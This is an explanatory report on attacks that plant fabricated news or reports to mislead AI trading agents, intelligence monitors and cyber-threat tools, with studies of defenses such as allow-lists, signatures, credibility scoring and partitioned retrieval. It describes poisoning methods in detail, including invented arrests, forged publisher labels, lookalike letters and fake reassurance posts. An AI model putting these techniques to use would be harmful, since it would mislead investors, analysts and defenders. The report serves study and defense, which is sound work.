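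Professional investors use AI to read news too. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) reports a survey of 27 people in finance, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds. Nineteen said it was at least somewhat common in their industry to use AI to judge the tone of news or trade on it, and 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead such a system into a bad trade. The sample is small and the team chose whom to invite, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

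### The 15-stock experiment

In an October 2026 study, Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to follow price trends. They recorded its decision on each of 15 US stocks, then added a fabricated item to its news and asked again. The agent and its variants made about 10,000 decisions in all.

An attack succeeded if the order changed in any way:

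success rate = runs in which the action or the number of shares changed / all runs

An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's trading decision, whatever the new trade was. About 95% of successful attacks changed the action, for example from "hold" to "sell", and the rest changed only the number of shares. The decision never changed in 150 queries with no fabricated news added, so random variation explains little of the result.

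| What the team planted | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One invented event, such as an arrest | 79% |
| Made-up technical indicators | 65% |
| One conclusion credited to several sources | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of indicators | 53% |
| A vague claim that sentiment had shifted | 51% |
| All false information | 62% |
| All commands | 14% |

Two reports about executives in legal or accounting trouble, each roughly 30 words long, changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. In a separate test with invented events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the report suggested, so an attacker could usually predict the resulting trade.

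Wang and Saxena argue that commands fail because they conflict with the agent's goal of trading with the trend, whereas a report of an arrest looks like information it can use to pursue that goal. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare agents with and without a goal, and commands may also fail because developers train models to resist them in the text they read. The gap in success rates may also be slightly smaller than it looks, because one of the four kinds of command was meant to make the agent misuse its tools, and this agent had none. Without that kind, the success rate for commands is 16%.

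### Wording and the planned trade

Small changes in wording sometimes determined whether a fabricated report had any effect. One report of a chief executive's arrest changed the trading agent's decision every time, but it stopped working when researchers removed either the source of the information or the urgent wording. Presenting the claim as unconfirmed reduced the success rate by 60% to 80%.

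Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to superficial signs of credibility more than to the claim itself. Their evidence is thin, because they tried each report on only one stock and ran each version five times. Removing the source also slightly changes the claim, since an arrest by federal investigators is more specific than an arrest with no agency named.

This may be consistent with Lu and Zhang's finding that publisher labels didn't affect forecasts, because the trading agent read the full report, including the source, rather than a summary that might have left it out.

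The effect also depended on what the agent had planned to do. Without false news, it planned to buy five of the stocks and leave the other ten alone. Made-up indicators changed 91% of its decisions about the ten stocks but only 12% of those about the five. Apparently they could give the agent a reason to trade but couldn't outweigh genuine indicators that already favored buying. Invented events changed 69% of the decisions to do nothing and all of the decisions to buy. The two groups contain different stocks, so the planned trade may not be the only cause of these differences. Success rates for false information ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, both of which the agent had planned to leave alone.

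An attack counted as successful only if it changed the agent's decision, which makes some attacks look weaker than they are. When the agent already owned a stock, it was going to sell anyway, so the measured success rate was 0%. Good news changed more decisions than bad news. A rumor of a friendly takeover succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a report that regulators were blocking a takeover. This is probably because an agent that owns no shares and plans no purchase often can't react to bad news.

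Some ordinary features of the agent offered protection. In a test on five stocks, fabricated reports succeeded 70% of the time when the agent had an aggressive trading style and 28% when it had a conservative one. Reports that named the wrong company succeeded only 7% of the time. Including as many as 240 other headlines did not change the effect of a report about an arrest, but those headlines were general market news, and none contradicted the claim as a company's denial would.

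### Checks on other models

The experiment was narrower than the figure of 10,000 decisions suggests. The main test used one trading day, so it repeated the same 15 decisions with different planted texts. The agent read daily prices, made each decision in one step and never traded real money. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind the best models of late 2026, but Wang and Saxena argue that retail investors will use cheap, fast models because opportunities to trade on news disappear quickly.

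They also tried the 12 most effective event reports on other models, using three stocks. In the main test, each fabricated item was labeled adversarial. This time, they compared a labeled version with one that looked like an ordinary headline.

| Model | Decisions changed, with the label | Decisions changed, as an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
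| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Anyone who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with the label would have concluded that it was immune. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the ordinary headline also appeared before the other news, while the labeled version appeared after it.

Reasoning helped only in some situations. On another set of five attacks, the success rate was 45% against GPT-5, 44% against the older GPT-4o and 65% against GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 didn't act on the invented arrest for the two stocks it had planned to leave alone, but on the other three it changed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs. A better model can notice when made-up indicators disagree with the real ones in its context, but a table of prices gives it no evidence against an invented arrest.

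### What the wrong trades cost

Wang and Saxena found that an attacker could use false news to choose the direction of an agent's trades, but the market determined whether the agent made or lost money. They ran the agent through two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowed money for each. A single false report made little difference. When false reports encouraged the agent to buy day after day, each one led it to put about $16,000 into the stock. It ended up $1,309 richer on average than it would have been without the attack, mostly because the chipmaker Micron did very well. Repeated reports of an arrest cost it $309 on average.

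Rizvani and colleagues found larger losses from one day of manipulation. Their simulated system traded ten large US stocks with $1 million, combining a price forecast with a language model's rating of news headlines. The attacker altered real headlines about one company in ways a human reader would not notice. One method replaced letters in the company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet, so the system no longer connected the headline with the company. The other added invisible negative words.

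Without an attack, the system returned 19.2% over 14 months. The two methods reduced that return by 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 17.7 points in the worst case. In the most favorable case, swapping the letters increased the return by 4.6 points.

One day's headlines about one company in ten had a surprisingly large effect by the end of 14 months. Rizvani and colleagues explain that changing one trade changes how much money is left for later trades, which then change too. But a harmless disturbance, such as a delayed headline, could start the same chain of changes. If the undisturbed run was also somewhat lucky, almost any disturbance would reduce the return on average. The 3.7 points may therefore overstate the effect of the attack itself.

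This attacker also needs more access than an outsider who can only publish, because they have to alter a genuine headline at its source or on its way to the trader. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, could often recognize the swapped letters, and its returns changed by only 0.5 points on average, compared with 2 points for GPT-5.

Subtler falsehoods seem to have less effect. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated attacker that made small changes to genuine Bitcoin news every day for 60 days and learned which changes worked. False items made up 69% of the news the trading agent retrieved, but only 16 of its 60 decisions (27%) changed, and some of those might have changed anyway. The attacker also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which an outsider could not do. Without that step, 14 decisions changed.

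When the agent also received a summary of Bitcoin's price history, the number fell to 11. The price history may have made the agent harder to mislead, but false items also fell to 42% of the news it retrieved, so it may just have read fewer of them. The attack barely reduced returns, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three less effective attacks raised them to between 40% and 53%, so returns over 60 days are a poor measure of harm.

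Other studies have examined teams of agents. Wang and Saxena report that in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), Sua and colleagues added misleading social media posts to the material that one agent in a team read, and that some ways of organizing the team and instructing its coordinator reduced the effect. Na and colleagues concluded in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) that no arrangement is inherently robust. Wang and Saxena's own results are consistent with both findings. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9% when one agent combined the views of three analysts, but was still 74% when the analysts debated.

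### Newer models and famous hoaxes

In their September 2026 study, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares of a stock and read either an invented report of an SEC investigation or a hoax that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
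|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation (invented for the study) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Explosion near the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |

The models usually sold everything, but Luna nearly always replied that the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report needed confirmation. It still sold on the Emulex release every time, perhaps because that hoax looked like an official company statement.

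Gemini seems to have recognized one of the hoaxes. When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold 96% of the time, which is the figure in the table. Tests that use famous hoaxes can therefore underestimate how often a model would trade on a new one.

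Two of the models sold every time in response to the report of an SEC investigation, even though it named no source. The finding that a false report needs a named source to work therefore probably doesn't apply to every model and claim. In the October study, a rumor of an SEC investigation changed only 29% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, perhaps partly because that agent had no shares to sell.

### How one headline causes a crash

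The harm could be much greater if many agents react to the same report. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in one stock, worth $100 a share, with up to 800 agents that made the same choices as the models they had tested. Each agent started with 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, roughly how long one popular agent design takes to reason. The market also included value traders, who represent professionals and buy whenever the price is below $100. In a run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the crash develops as follows.

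1. The false report of an SEC investigation reaches about 14 in 15 agents, the share of academic designs that read news. By itself, it lowers the price by only 0.1%.
2. At its next decision, each of these agents sells all its shares in one order. Together they sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 per second.
3. The value traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar that the price is below $100. They can absorb 467 shares per second only once the price has fallen by about 467/80 = $5.80.
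4. The orders arrive unevenly, and each one moves the price more when the market is volatile, so the price briefly falls further. Its lowest point is 9.6% below $100 on average.
5. The agents run out of shares to sell, and the value traders push the price back up within minutes. By then, the investors who own the agents have lost 5.2% of their holdings.

The speed of selling affects the price more than the amount sold. In the same market, spreading the sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by only 2.6%.

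The study counts a fall of at least 5% as a crash. The false report caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. An attacker who had sold borrowed shares beforehand could have profited without hacking any of the agents.

Agents can crash the market even when they aren't identical. An equal mix of the three models did so as often as DeepSeek alone. Giving the agents five different investor personalities, from cautious retiree to day trader, reduced crashes from 92% of runs to 4% with 200 agents, but made no difference with 400. Varying the time between decisions helped more. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Varied timing is probably more realistic, because customers set up their agents separately.

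Other evidence suggests that language models make similar mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together. More capable models behaved more alike in the simulation. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC how it would deal with "correlated trading decisions" by AI agents.

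DeepSeek's agents could also make a crash worse without any false news. They tended to sell when the price had fallen and their shares were worth less than they had paid. A large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, but by 17.3% with 400 of these agents in the market.

### Whether professional traders would absorb the shock

Doubling the number of professional value traders in the simulation stopped 200 agents from crashing the market, but 400 agents still crashed it every time. The trading pause that US exchanges apply when a large stock's price moves too fast never started in the runs with the false report, so it gave the value traders no extra time.

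The simulated market was about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock. Wang and Saxena found that in a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents, or about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood, would be enough to cause a crash. But all 1,500 would have to own the same stock and receive the same report at about the same time. Each would also need $30,000 in that stock, which seems like a lot for a retail account.

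Real professionals differ from the simulated ones in ways that could make a crash either worse or milder. The simulated value traders always knew the stock was worth $100, whereas a real trader has to judge whether the report is true. Research on the 2010 "flash crash", which Wang and Saxena used to design their market, found that trades moved the price more as volatility rose. Fast traders also reportedly canceled orders after the Associated Press tweet. On the other hand, United's shares began to recover in 2008 before Bloomberg reported the airline's denial. Investors also seem to have discounted the deceptive articles that Clarke and colleagues studied, though those articles didn't require a decision within minutes.

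Some AI agents might buy after a fall too. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested agents on 409 drops in large US stocks after bad news, and one based on Gemini called almost every drop an overreaction. In the September simulation, Gemini's agents bought some of the dips, and 400 of them deepened the crash from 9.2% to only 10.8%. But they also sold every time they read the report of an SEC investigation, so they would have helped start the crash, after which others might buy.

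If a few hundred retail agents sold shares in a heavily traded company, professional traders would probably absorb the sales easily. Halden's share price would be easier to move because fewer professionals would be ready to buy at short notice. But fewer agents would own Halden's shares, and the price would crash only if enough of them sold within the same few minutes.

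## Planted reports in intelligence and cyber-threat monitoring

Intelligence agencies rarely publish their assessments, so a planted report could distort one for months without anyone outside the agency knowing. False news that crashes a share price is easier to detect because the crash is public, and someone usually finds the cause within hours.

### From collection to assessment

Open-source intelligence starts with collecting public material such as news, social media posts and satellite images. Palmieri and colleagues describe the next steps as structuring the material and picking out people, places and events. Analysts then interpret it, compare it with other sources and write a report for decision-makers.

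Agencies say they use AI, such as the CIA's Osiris tool, to cope with the volume of public information. The US intelligence agencies' open-source strategy for 2024–2026 describes generative AI as a way to find patterns and summarize large amounts of text, but warns that it can make things up. Palmieri and colleagues recommend using AI to collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verifying it. However, an analyst who sees only a summary may not realize which claims need checking.

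Time pressure increases the risk from planted reports. Ray Goswami (2026) points out in *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy* that the first assessment of an event, which analysts may write within minutes, relies mainly on open sources because secret reports take longer to obtain and vet. A planted story can therefore be the first report a policymaker sees. People also tend to give too much weight to the first information they receive (anchoring bias), so the story may still influence decisions after better reports arrive.

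Corrections are also less likely. Emulex denied the false press release within minutes because it could see its share price collapsing. A government might deny a planted article that it noticed, but it wouldn't know that a foreign agency had believed the article.

Planted items can add up even if each has only a small effect. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a country is turning a port into a naval base, and a rival plants one mildly suggestive item a month. If each item multiplies the odds by 1.5, the first raises the estimate to only about 7%, a change unlikely to be questioned. After six items, the estimate is about 37%. If the analyst's monthly reports go into the archive that the agency's AI searches, the planted claims will also start to appear there as the agency's own reporting.

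### Certainty and noise

Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig distinguished two kinds of deception in "Propositions on Military Deception" (1982). One makes the target confident of something false. The historian Barton Whaley wrote that the ideal is an enemy who is "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies persuaded German commanders that the main attack would come at Calais, and Germany kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings.

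The other kind leaves the target unsure what to believe, often by burying the truth in noise. Noise can have this effect even if nobody planted it. Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the United States had collected signs of the coming Japanese attack but could not pick them out from many irrelevant or misleading ones.

Deception planners traditionally try to reinforce what the target already believes, because changing someone's mind is harder. German commanders, for example, already expected an attack at Calais. Language models seem easier to persuade. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, a single invented article reversed about three-quarters of the prediction-market forecasts that had pointed the other way.

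Noise doesn't tire a model, but a flood of planted pages can push out genuine ones because the model reads only a limited number of passages. Planted contradictions may not make a model less confident either, since Zhang and Stadie's models stayed confident when articles conflicted. The people who receive a monitor's alerts are easier to overwhelm. A typical security team gets several thousand alerts a day and ignores most of them, according to *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026).

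### Material planted for open-source investigators

Ray Goswami uses the term counter-OSINT for manipulating public information to deceive the people who collect it. One example is Ukraine's campaign in the summer of 2022, which encouraged Russia to expect the main counterattack around Kherson, in the south. Ukraine then surprised Russian forces near Kharkiv, in the northeast. Goswami describes this as a disinformation campaign that exploited what Russian commanders already believed. But Ukraine also attacked around Kherson, so its announcements were at least partly true, and it is hard to tell how much of the surprise came from the deception.

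Spies need public records that support their cover stories. Ray Goswami cites a Russian intelligence officer who tried to join the International Criminal Court in The Hague in 2022 under the name Viktor Muller Ferreira. His handlers had built an online profile to convince anyone who checked his background. An AI system that screened job applicants by searching the web would have found this profile and might have counted it in his favor.

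Planted material can also be data. In June 2021, public ship-tracking services falsely showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving Odesa and approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H I Sutton reported for USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. The researcher Bjorn Bergman later found false tracks for nearly 100 warships but could not establish who had created them. A monitor that read only tracking data could have reported a military provocation that never happened.

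In *Evidence Poisoning*, the investigator Dekens explains how an AI summary can make weak evidence look stronger. In one hypothetical example, an anonymous account claims that an activist group is planning violence. Other accounts repeat the claim, and a low-quality news site writes it up. In a second hypothetical example, an analyst asks an AI tool about threats to an event and reads that "several online sources" have linked a group to planned disruption. If all those sources go back to one post, the summary has left out the detail that would have made the analyst suspicious.

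None of these cases shows planted material steering an intelligence agency's AI system. The public record doesn't show how often this happens, because an agency might not detect such an attack, and if it did, it would have good reasons to keep it secret. Cyber-threat monitoring provides better evidence because researchers can experiment on similar systems.

### How a false report gets a harmless address blocked

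Cyber-threat intelligence is information about hackers and their methods. Much of it consists of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the internet addresses, domain names and files an attacker has used. Security companies publish indicators so that other organizations can look for or block them.

Suppose someone publishes a convincing analysis of new malware and falsely lists the address of Halden Freight's booking system as belonging to the attackers. A monitor extracts the address and adds it to a feed, and every subscriber's firewall blocks it. Halden's customers can no longer book deliveries, although nobody has tampered with Halden's computers.

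People still do much of the work of producing indicators. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organizations who turn evidence of attacks into reports for others, and only three used language models. The survey doesn't cover systems that read other people's published reports, where an outsider's false report would enter.

Kekatos and colleagues developed a system meant to prevent hasty blocking as part of a project that includes Romania's national cybersecurity directorate. The system runs malware on an isolated computer and records what the malware does. An address the malware contacts becomes eligible for automatic blocking only after a second source also lists it.

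However, one listing in an open feed is enough to make an address eligible for blocking, even if the feed lists it under a different threat. Malware sometimes contacts legitimate websites, so a single false listing could make a harmless address eligible. Kekatos and colleagues tested the system only up to the point where blocking would begin, so they did not measure how often this would happen.

*NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) cites a real case of planted files, which researchers at the security company McAfee found on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. Someone had used a program to make many altered copies of one piece of ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) and uploaded them. Some copies no longer worked, but security tools still counted them as the same family, so the ransomware seemed to be spreading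 more than it was. The uploader's motive is unknown, and the case doesn't show that the files led anyone to a wrong decision.

False claims of data theft are more common. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, note that scammers repeatedly advertise supposedly stolen data that is invented or years old, and that news outlets and threat feeds sometimes repeat the claims before anyone checks them. They also say that organizations rarely disclose confirmed attacks on threat-intelligence platforms.

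### Tests on professionals and classifiers

In an early experiment with human readers, published in 2021, Priyanka Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on security reports and had it continue the opening sentences of 56 genuine reports. Ten cybersecurity professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes.

The professionals accepted 79% of the fakes and 74% of the genuine texts as true, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart. The group was small, and they were not allowed to look anything up, as professionals normally would to check a report. The study is good evidence that style alone is a poor guide to whether a text is genuine, even for experts, but it doesn't show how often they would act on a fake at work.

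The fake reports could do harm without causing a false alarm. The Conversation's *Study shows AI-generated fake reports fool experts* describes a fake report about attacks on airlines' flight data that could have sent analysts looking for software flaws that didn't exist while a real one went unfixed.

Shafee and colleagues tested automated classifiers that decide which posts are about security and should go to an analyst. They had GPT-4o rewrite 11,074 real security posts from Twitter, keeping a few key terms and the general structure but making the posts no longer about security. A warning about a software vulnerability might become an announcement of a system upgrade with a similar-looking reference number. A classifier built to identify security posts accepted 97% of the fakes, GPT-4o accepted 75%, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%.

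These figures measure whether a program classifies a text as security-related, not whether it treats a false claim as true, so they are most relevant to the danger of noise. In another test, Shafee and colleagues generated ten paraphrases of every genuine post, and the specialized classifier let 88% of them through. An analyst would have received about nine extra copies of each warning. Even if roughly accurate, these copies could make other warnings harder to find.

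Fakes can do lasting damage if the operator retrains the classifier on posts that it accepted. The team gradually added 9,402 fakes to the training data, labeled as genuine:

| Fakes added in total | Genuine warnings caught | Accepted posts that were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93% | 94% |
| 4,500 | 90% | 91% |
| 7,242 | 77% | 79% |
| 9,402 | 49% | 69% |

It took thousands of fakes to make the classifier miss half of the real warnings. The experiment also assumed that human analysts would confirm every fake. Analysts had reviewed the texts beforehand, but they knew the texts were fake and judged only whether they resembled security reports. A working analyst would probably reject a fake warning after looking up its reference number.

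#### False alarms without an attacker

AI systems raise many false alarms even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *LODESTONE* (2026) presents a system that uses published threat reports to help investigate computer activity. In 22 cases with no attack, 34% of the system's reports still described one. The rate was 36% to 86% for other AI agents that produced reports.

*Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models recognized many malicious addresses and domains but were poor at recognizing harmless ones. In four of the study's tests, models wrongly flagged 18 to 51 of 52 harmless indicators.

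Genuine reports can cause such mistakes because of the background they include. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) explains that a report on one attack often mentions other groups that have used the same methods, and a model may confuse them with the group responsible. An attacker might exploit this by mentioning a harmless address in an otherwise accurate report. Because models often make ordinary errors, an operator who found a wrongly blocked address would probably assume that the model had made a mistake and not suspect an attack.

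### How a false report hides a real threat

An attacker can also publish false reassurance before an attack. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, imagined a hacker who had registered a new domain for future use in an attack. The researchers wrote a blog post in which an invented security company said it had investigated the domain and found it harmless, and advised readers to suppress alerts about it. They added the post to a collection of about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news. When they asked a language model about the domain, the model answered that it was benign and cited the post.

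When given a credibility score for each source, the model replied that it didn't know. Jia and colleagues also tested five questions about well-known hacking groups, with ten planted passages for each. With the scores, the model answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which the search had returned only planted passages. The researchers call these cases illustrative, and five questions and one domain are too few to estimate a success rate. But a new domain is a data void, because nobody else has a reason to write about it before the attack.

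In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested a similar attack on AI agents that look for ways to exploit real software vulnerabilities, as a company might do to test its own defenses. For each of 11 vulnerabilities, the team wrote a plausible technical article containing a false claim, for example that a built-in protection made the usual exploit fail. Each article took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

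Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the false claim for seven of the vulnerabilities, all of them newer than its training data. It rejected the claims about three older, widely documented ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used Java software. It also rejected a claim about a new vulnerability in the database program Redis, because it already had enough information about how Redis works. An earlier model had accepted that claim.

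Park and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model can check. It can reject a false claim that contradicts the program's code or what it learned in training. For the seven vulnerabilities, the claims were about how the software behaves while running, which the model couldn't check against the vulnerability's description. They conclude that models consistently accept such claims. This conclusion is partly circular, because they used the results to help decide which claims belonged in this category. The split between old and new vulnerabilities isn't circular, but it rests on only 11 cases.

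A company's defensive AI system could make the same mistake and move a dangerous flaw to the bottom of the repair list, but the team didn't test such a system. The risk would be greatest in the first days after a flaw becomes public, when few reliable articles cover it and attackers can still reach many unpatched computers.

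## Checking sources and weighing conflicting evidence

When a claim is too new to compare with the model's training data, an operator can check who published it, examine the text, limit how much any one page counts, or look for independent confirmation. Each method stops some planted articles but can also block or delay genuine news, even when nobody is attacking.

### Allow-lists and forged names

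Lu and Zhang tested an allow-list, which limits a monitor to articles from approved publishers. Their list contained the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often among the roughly 10,600 in their archive. They again planted five false articles per question. When these came from obscure sites, the list made the attack ineffective. Only 14% of forecasts that started below 50% moved to "yes", about as many as would by chance. Forecasts based on genuine news were as accurate as they were without the list.

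They then relabeled the same articles with the names of listed publishers, and 77% of forecasts crossed, compared with 74% when there was no list. A publisher's name in a crawled archive is text that came with the page, so whoever writes the page can use any name. The monitor would have to check which website the crawler visited, which is much harder to fake.

An attacker could still publish through a site on an allow-list. Zhang and Stadie point out that such a list would probably include paid press-release services. In 2021, someone used one of these, GlobeNewswire, to announce a fake partnership between Walmart and the digital currency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the partnership. Choosing publishers by how often they appear also favors volume over reliability, so a prolific propaganda network like Pravda might qualify.

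Letting the model choose which source to trust isn't safer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting information about an invented person, company or place. Eleven of the models trusted government agencies and newspapers more than individuals and social media users. But the newspapers were invented too, so a name that sounded like a newspaper's was enough to gain that trust. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing confirms the claim.

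### What a signature proves

A digital signature makes a publisher's name much harder to forge. The publisher keeps one key secret and gives out a matching public key. Its software computes a short fingerprint of the article and signs it with the secret key. A monitor recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a word or signed with a different key. C2PA, a standard backed by companies including Adobe and Microsoft, attaches signed records of this kind to images, videos and other files.

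Signatures would stop the relabeling attack, but Wang and Saxena warn that "a signature binds origin, not truth". The hackers' tweet about the White House came from the Associated Press's real account. The fake Vinci release came from vinci.group, and a valid signature would only have confirmed that it came from that domain. Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents could act only on claims the company itself has attested, for example in a filing on EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system. However, Zhang and Stadie cite a 2015 case in which someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, and Avon's shares rose 20%.

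Signatures are most useful for statements a company makes about itself. If Vinci had always signed its releases, a monitor could have rejected both the original hoax and the fake denial that followed. But companies rarely sign bad news early. Halden wouldn't issue a signed statement that it was talking to insolvency lawyers, so a monitor that required one would miss a true account from a reporter or an employee. Wang and Saxena acknowledge this drawback and did not test the idea.

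### Scoring sources with AuthRank

Jia and colleagues built AuthRank to estimate a document's credibility from its connections to other documents, much as Google used links between web pages. It doesn't rely on explicit citations, because threat reports rarely link to one another and a report may cite another in order to refute it. The score comes from four steps:

1. For each pair of documents on similar topics, a language model rates from 0 to 1 how far the later document continues the earlier one's claims. AuthRank treats this as a citation of the earlier document.
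2. PageRank runs on these citations, and stronger citations pass on more credit.
3. Once a document passes a chosen age, its score falls by one percentage point for each further month.
4. AuthRank adds the average score of the author's previous documents and rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

The search then fetches twice as many passages as the model will read and keeps the highest-scoring half. The model sees the scores and has instructions to favor passages with higher scores.

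On a standard set of questions with one to five planted documents each, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. For the four questions about hacking groups that the model answered correctly, the best genuine source scored 0.85 to 0.94 and the best planted source scored 0.25 to 0.33.

Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the scoring. An attacker who did could publish documents that support one another, much as people linked websites together to raise their Google rankings. Genuine documents can also raise a planted document's score if it is mostly true, and the researchers saw some cases where the scoring mistakenly connected the two.

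The larger problem is that only later documents can cite a report, so one published this morning gets the lowest possible PageRank whether it is true or false. Only its author's record can raise its score. The blog post that called a malicious domain harmless scored only 0.05, but a genuine first warning from an unknown researcher would probably have scored just as low. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it would happen.

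### Detecting machine-written text

Language models tend to write predictable text, so a detector can look for articles that are too predictable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of words or pieces of words and pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to each one after reading those before it. A perplexity of 3 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely words each time.

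Lu and Zhang's false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A filter that wrongly removed 5% of genuine articles caught every false one. But when their generator used less predictable wording, the filter caught only 31%, and the rest still moved 67% of forecasts from one side of 50% to the other.

Articles from newer models may pass detectors without such adjustments. Zhang and Stadie ran a different detector on 230 articles that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for prediction-market questions, and 226 fell within the normal range for genuine news. Detectors also test authorship rather than accuracy, so they would miss a hoax written by a person, such as the Emulex release, and might remove an accurate report that a journalist had drafted with AI.

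### Judging whether a report is false

Zhang and Stadie also used their test for fabricated passages as a filter, having the forecasting model discard every passage it judged false. The filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the rate when no false article is present. It also removed 34% of genuine passages and 47% of the fresh genuine articles the team added as a test.

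Filters are least reliable on the newest reports because a false breaking report can look exactly like a true one. If a filter uses only the text, and true and false reports share the same features, any rule that removes 90% of the false reports will also remove 90% of the true ones. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend comparing filters at the same false-alarm rate on realistic news, because a filter can catch every false report by rejecting everything.

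The filter was much weaker against genuine articles with one fact changed. It removed only 35% of them, and they reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. Such articles change the model's forecast less often than completely invented ones, but they contain little for the filter to detect.

### Splitting the evidence

Partitioned retrieval limits the influence of false articles without trying to identify them. The system divides the evidence into separate parts, makes a forecast from each part and reports the median, so one bad page can influence only one of the forecasts.

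Suppose a lender's system makes seven forecasts of the probability that Halden will default, each from different articles. Any forecast that uses a planted article rises to 90%. The table shows the worst case for the lender, in which the planted article always affects the lowest forecasts.

| Poisoned forecasts | All seven forecasts, in order | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12%, 15%, 18%, 20%, 22%, 24%, 27% | 20% | 20% |
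| One | 15%, 18%, 20%, 22%, 24%, 27%, 90% | 22% | 31% |
| Three | 20%, 22%, 24%, 27%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 27% | 52% |
| Four | 22%, 24%, 27%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 62% |

The median barely changes until the attacker controls four of the seven forecasts. It then jumps to 90% and is worse than the average.

Lu and Zhang's results fit this pattern. Their system made about seven forecasts, one from each article it kept and one without any articles. With one planted article, 18% of forecasts crossed 50%, compared with 56% without the defense. With five planted articles, 52% crossed. The system usually kept about four of the five, just enough to control the median of seven forecasts. On genuine news, forecasting from each article separately was more accurate (the Brier score fell from 0.250 to 0.222) because these small models had been raising their estimates whenever they read more articles together.

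Zhang and Stadie split the archive into eight parts and ran eight forecasts, each of which could search only its own part. When a false article reached one forecast instead of all eight, the reversal rate fell from 82% to 14%. But four articles that described the invented event from different angles ended up in several parts and raised the rate to 38%, about the same as without partitioning.

#### Combining the filter with partitioning

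Each defense failed against a different attack, so Zhang and Stadie also tried combining them, with the filter checking the passages inside each part. The table shows how many opposing forecasts reversed when the system did its own searching. About 9% reverse even without an attack.

| Planted material | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| One invented article | 15% | 11% |
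| Four invented articles, different angles | 38% | 11% |
| Four altered versions of a genuine article | 17% | 7% |
| Sixteen altered versions of a genuine article | 26% | 18% |

The filter removed nearly all the invented articles, and the median limited the effect of the altered ones that got through, but sixteen altered versions were enough to overcome both. The 18% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 42 questions, but it met the team's preset standard for a successful attack.

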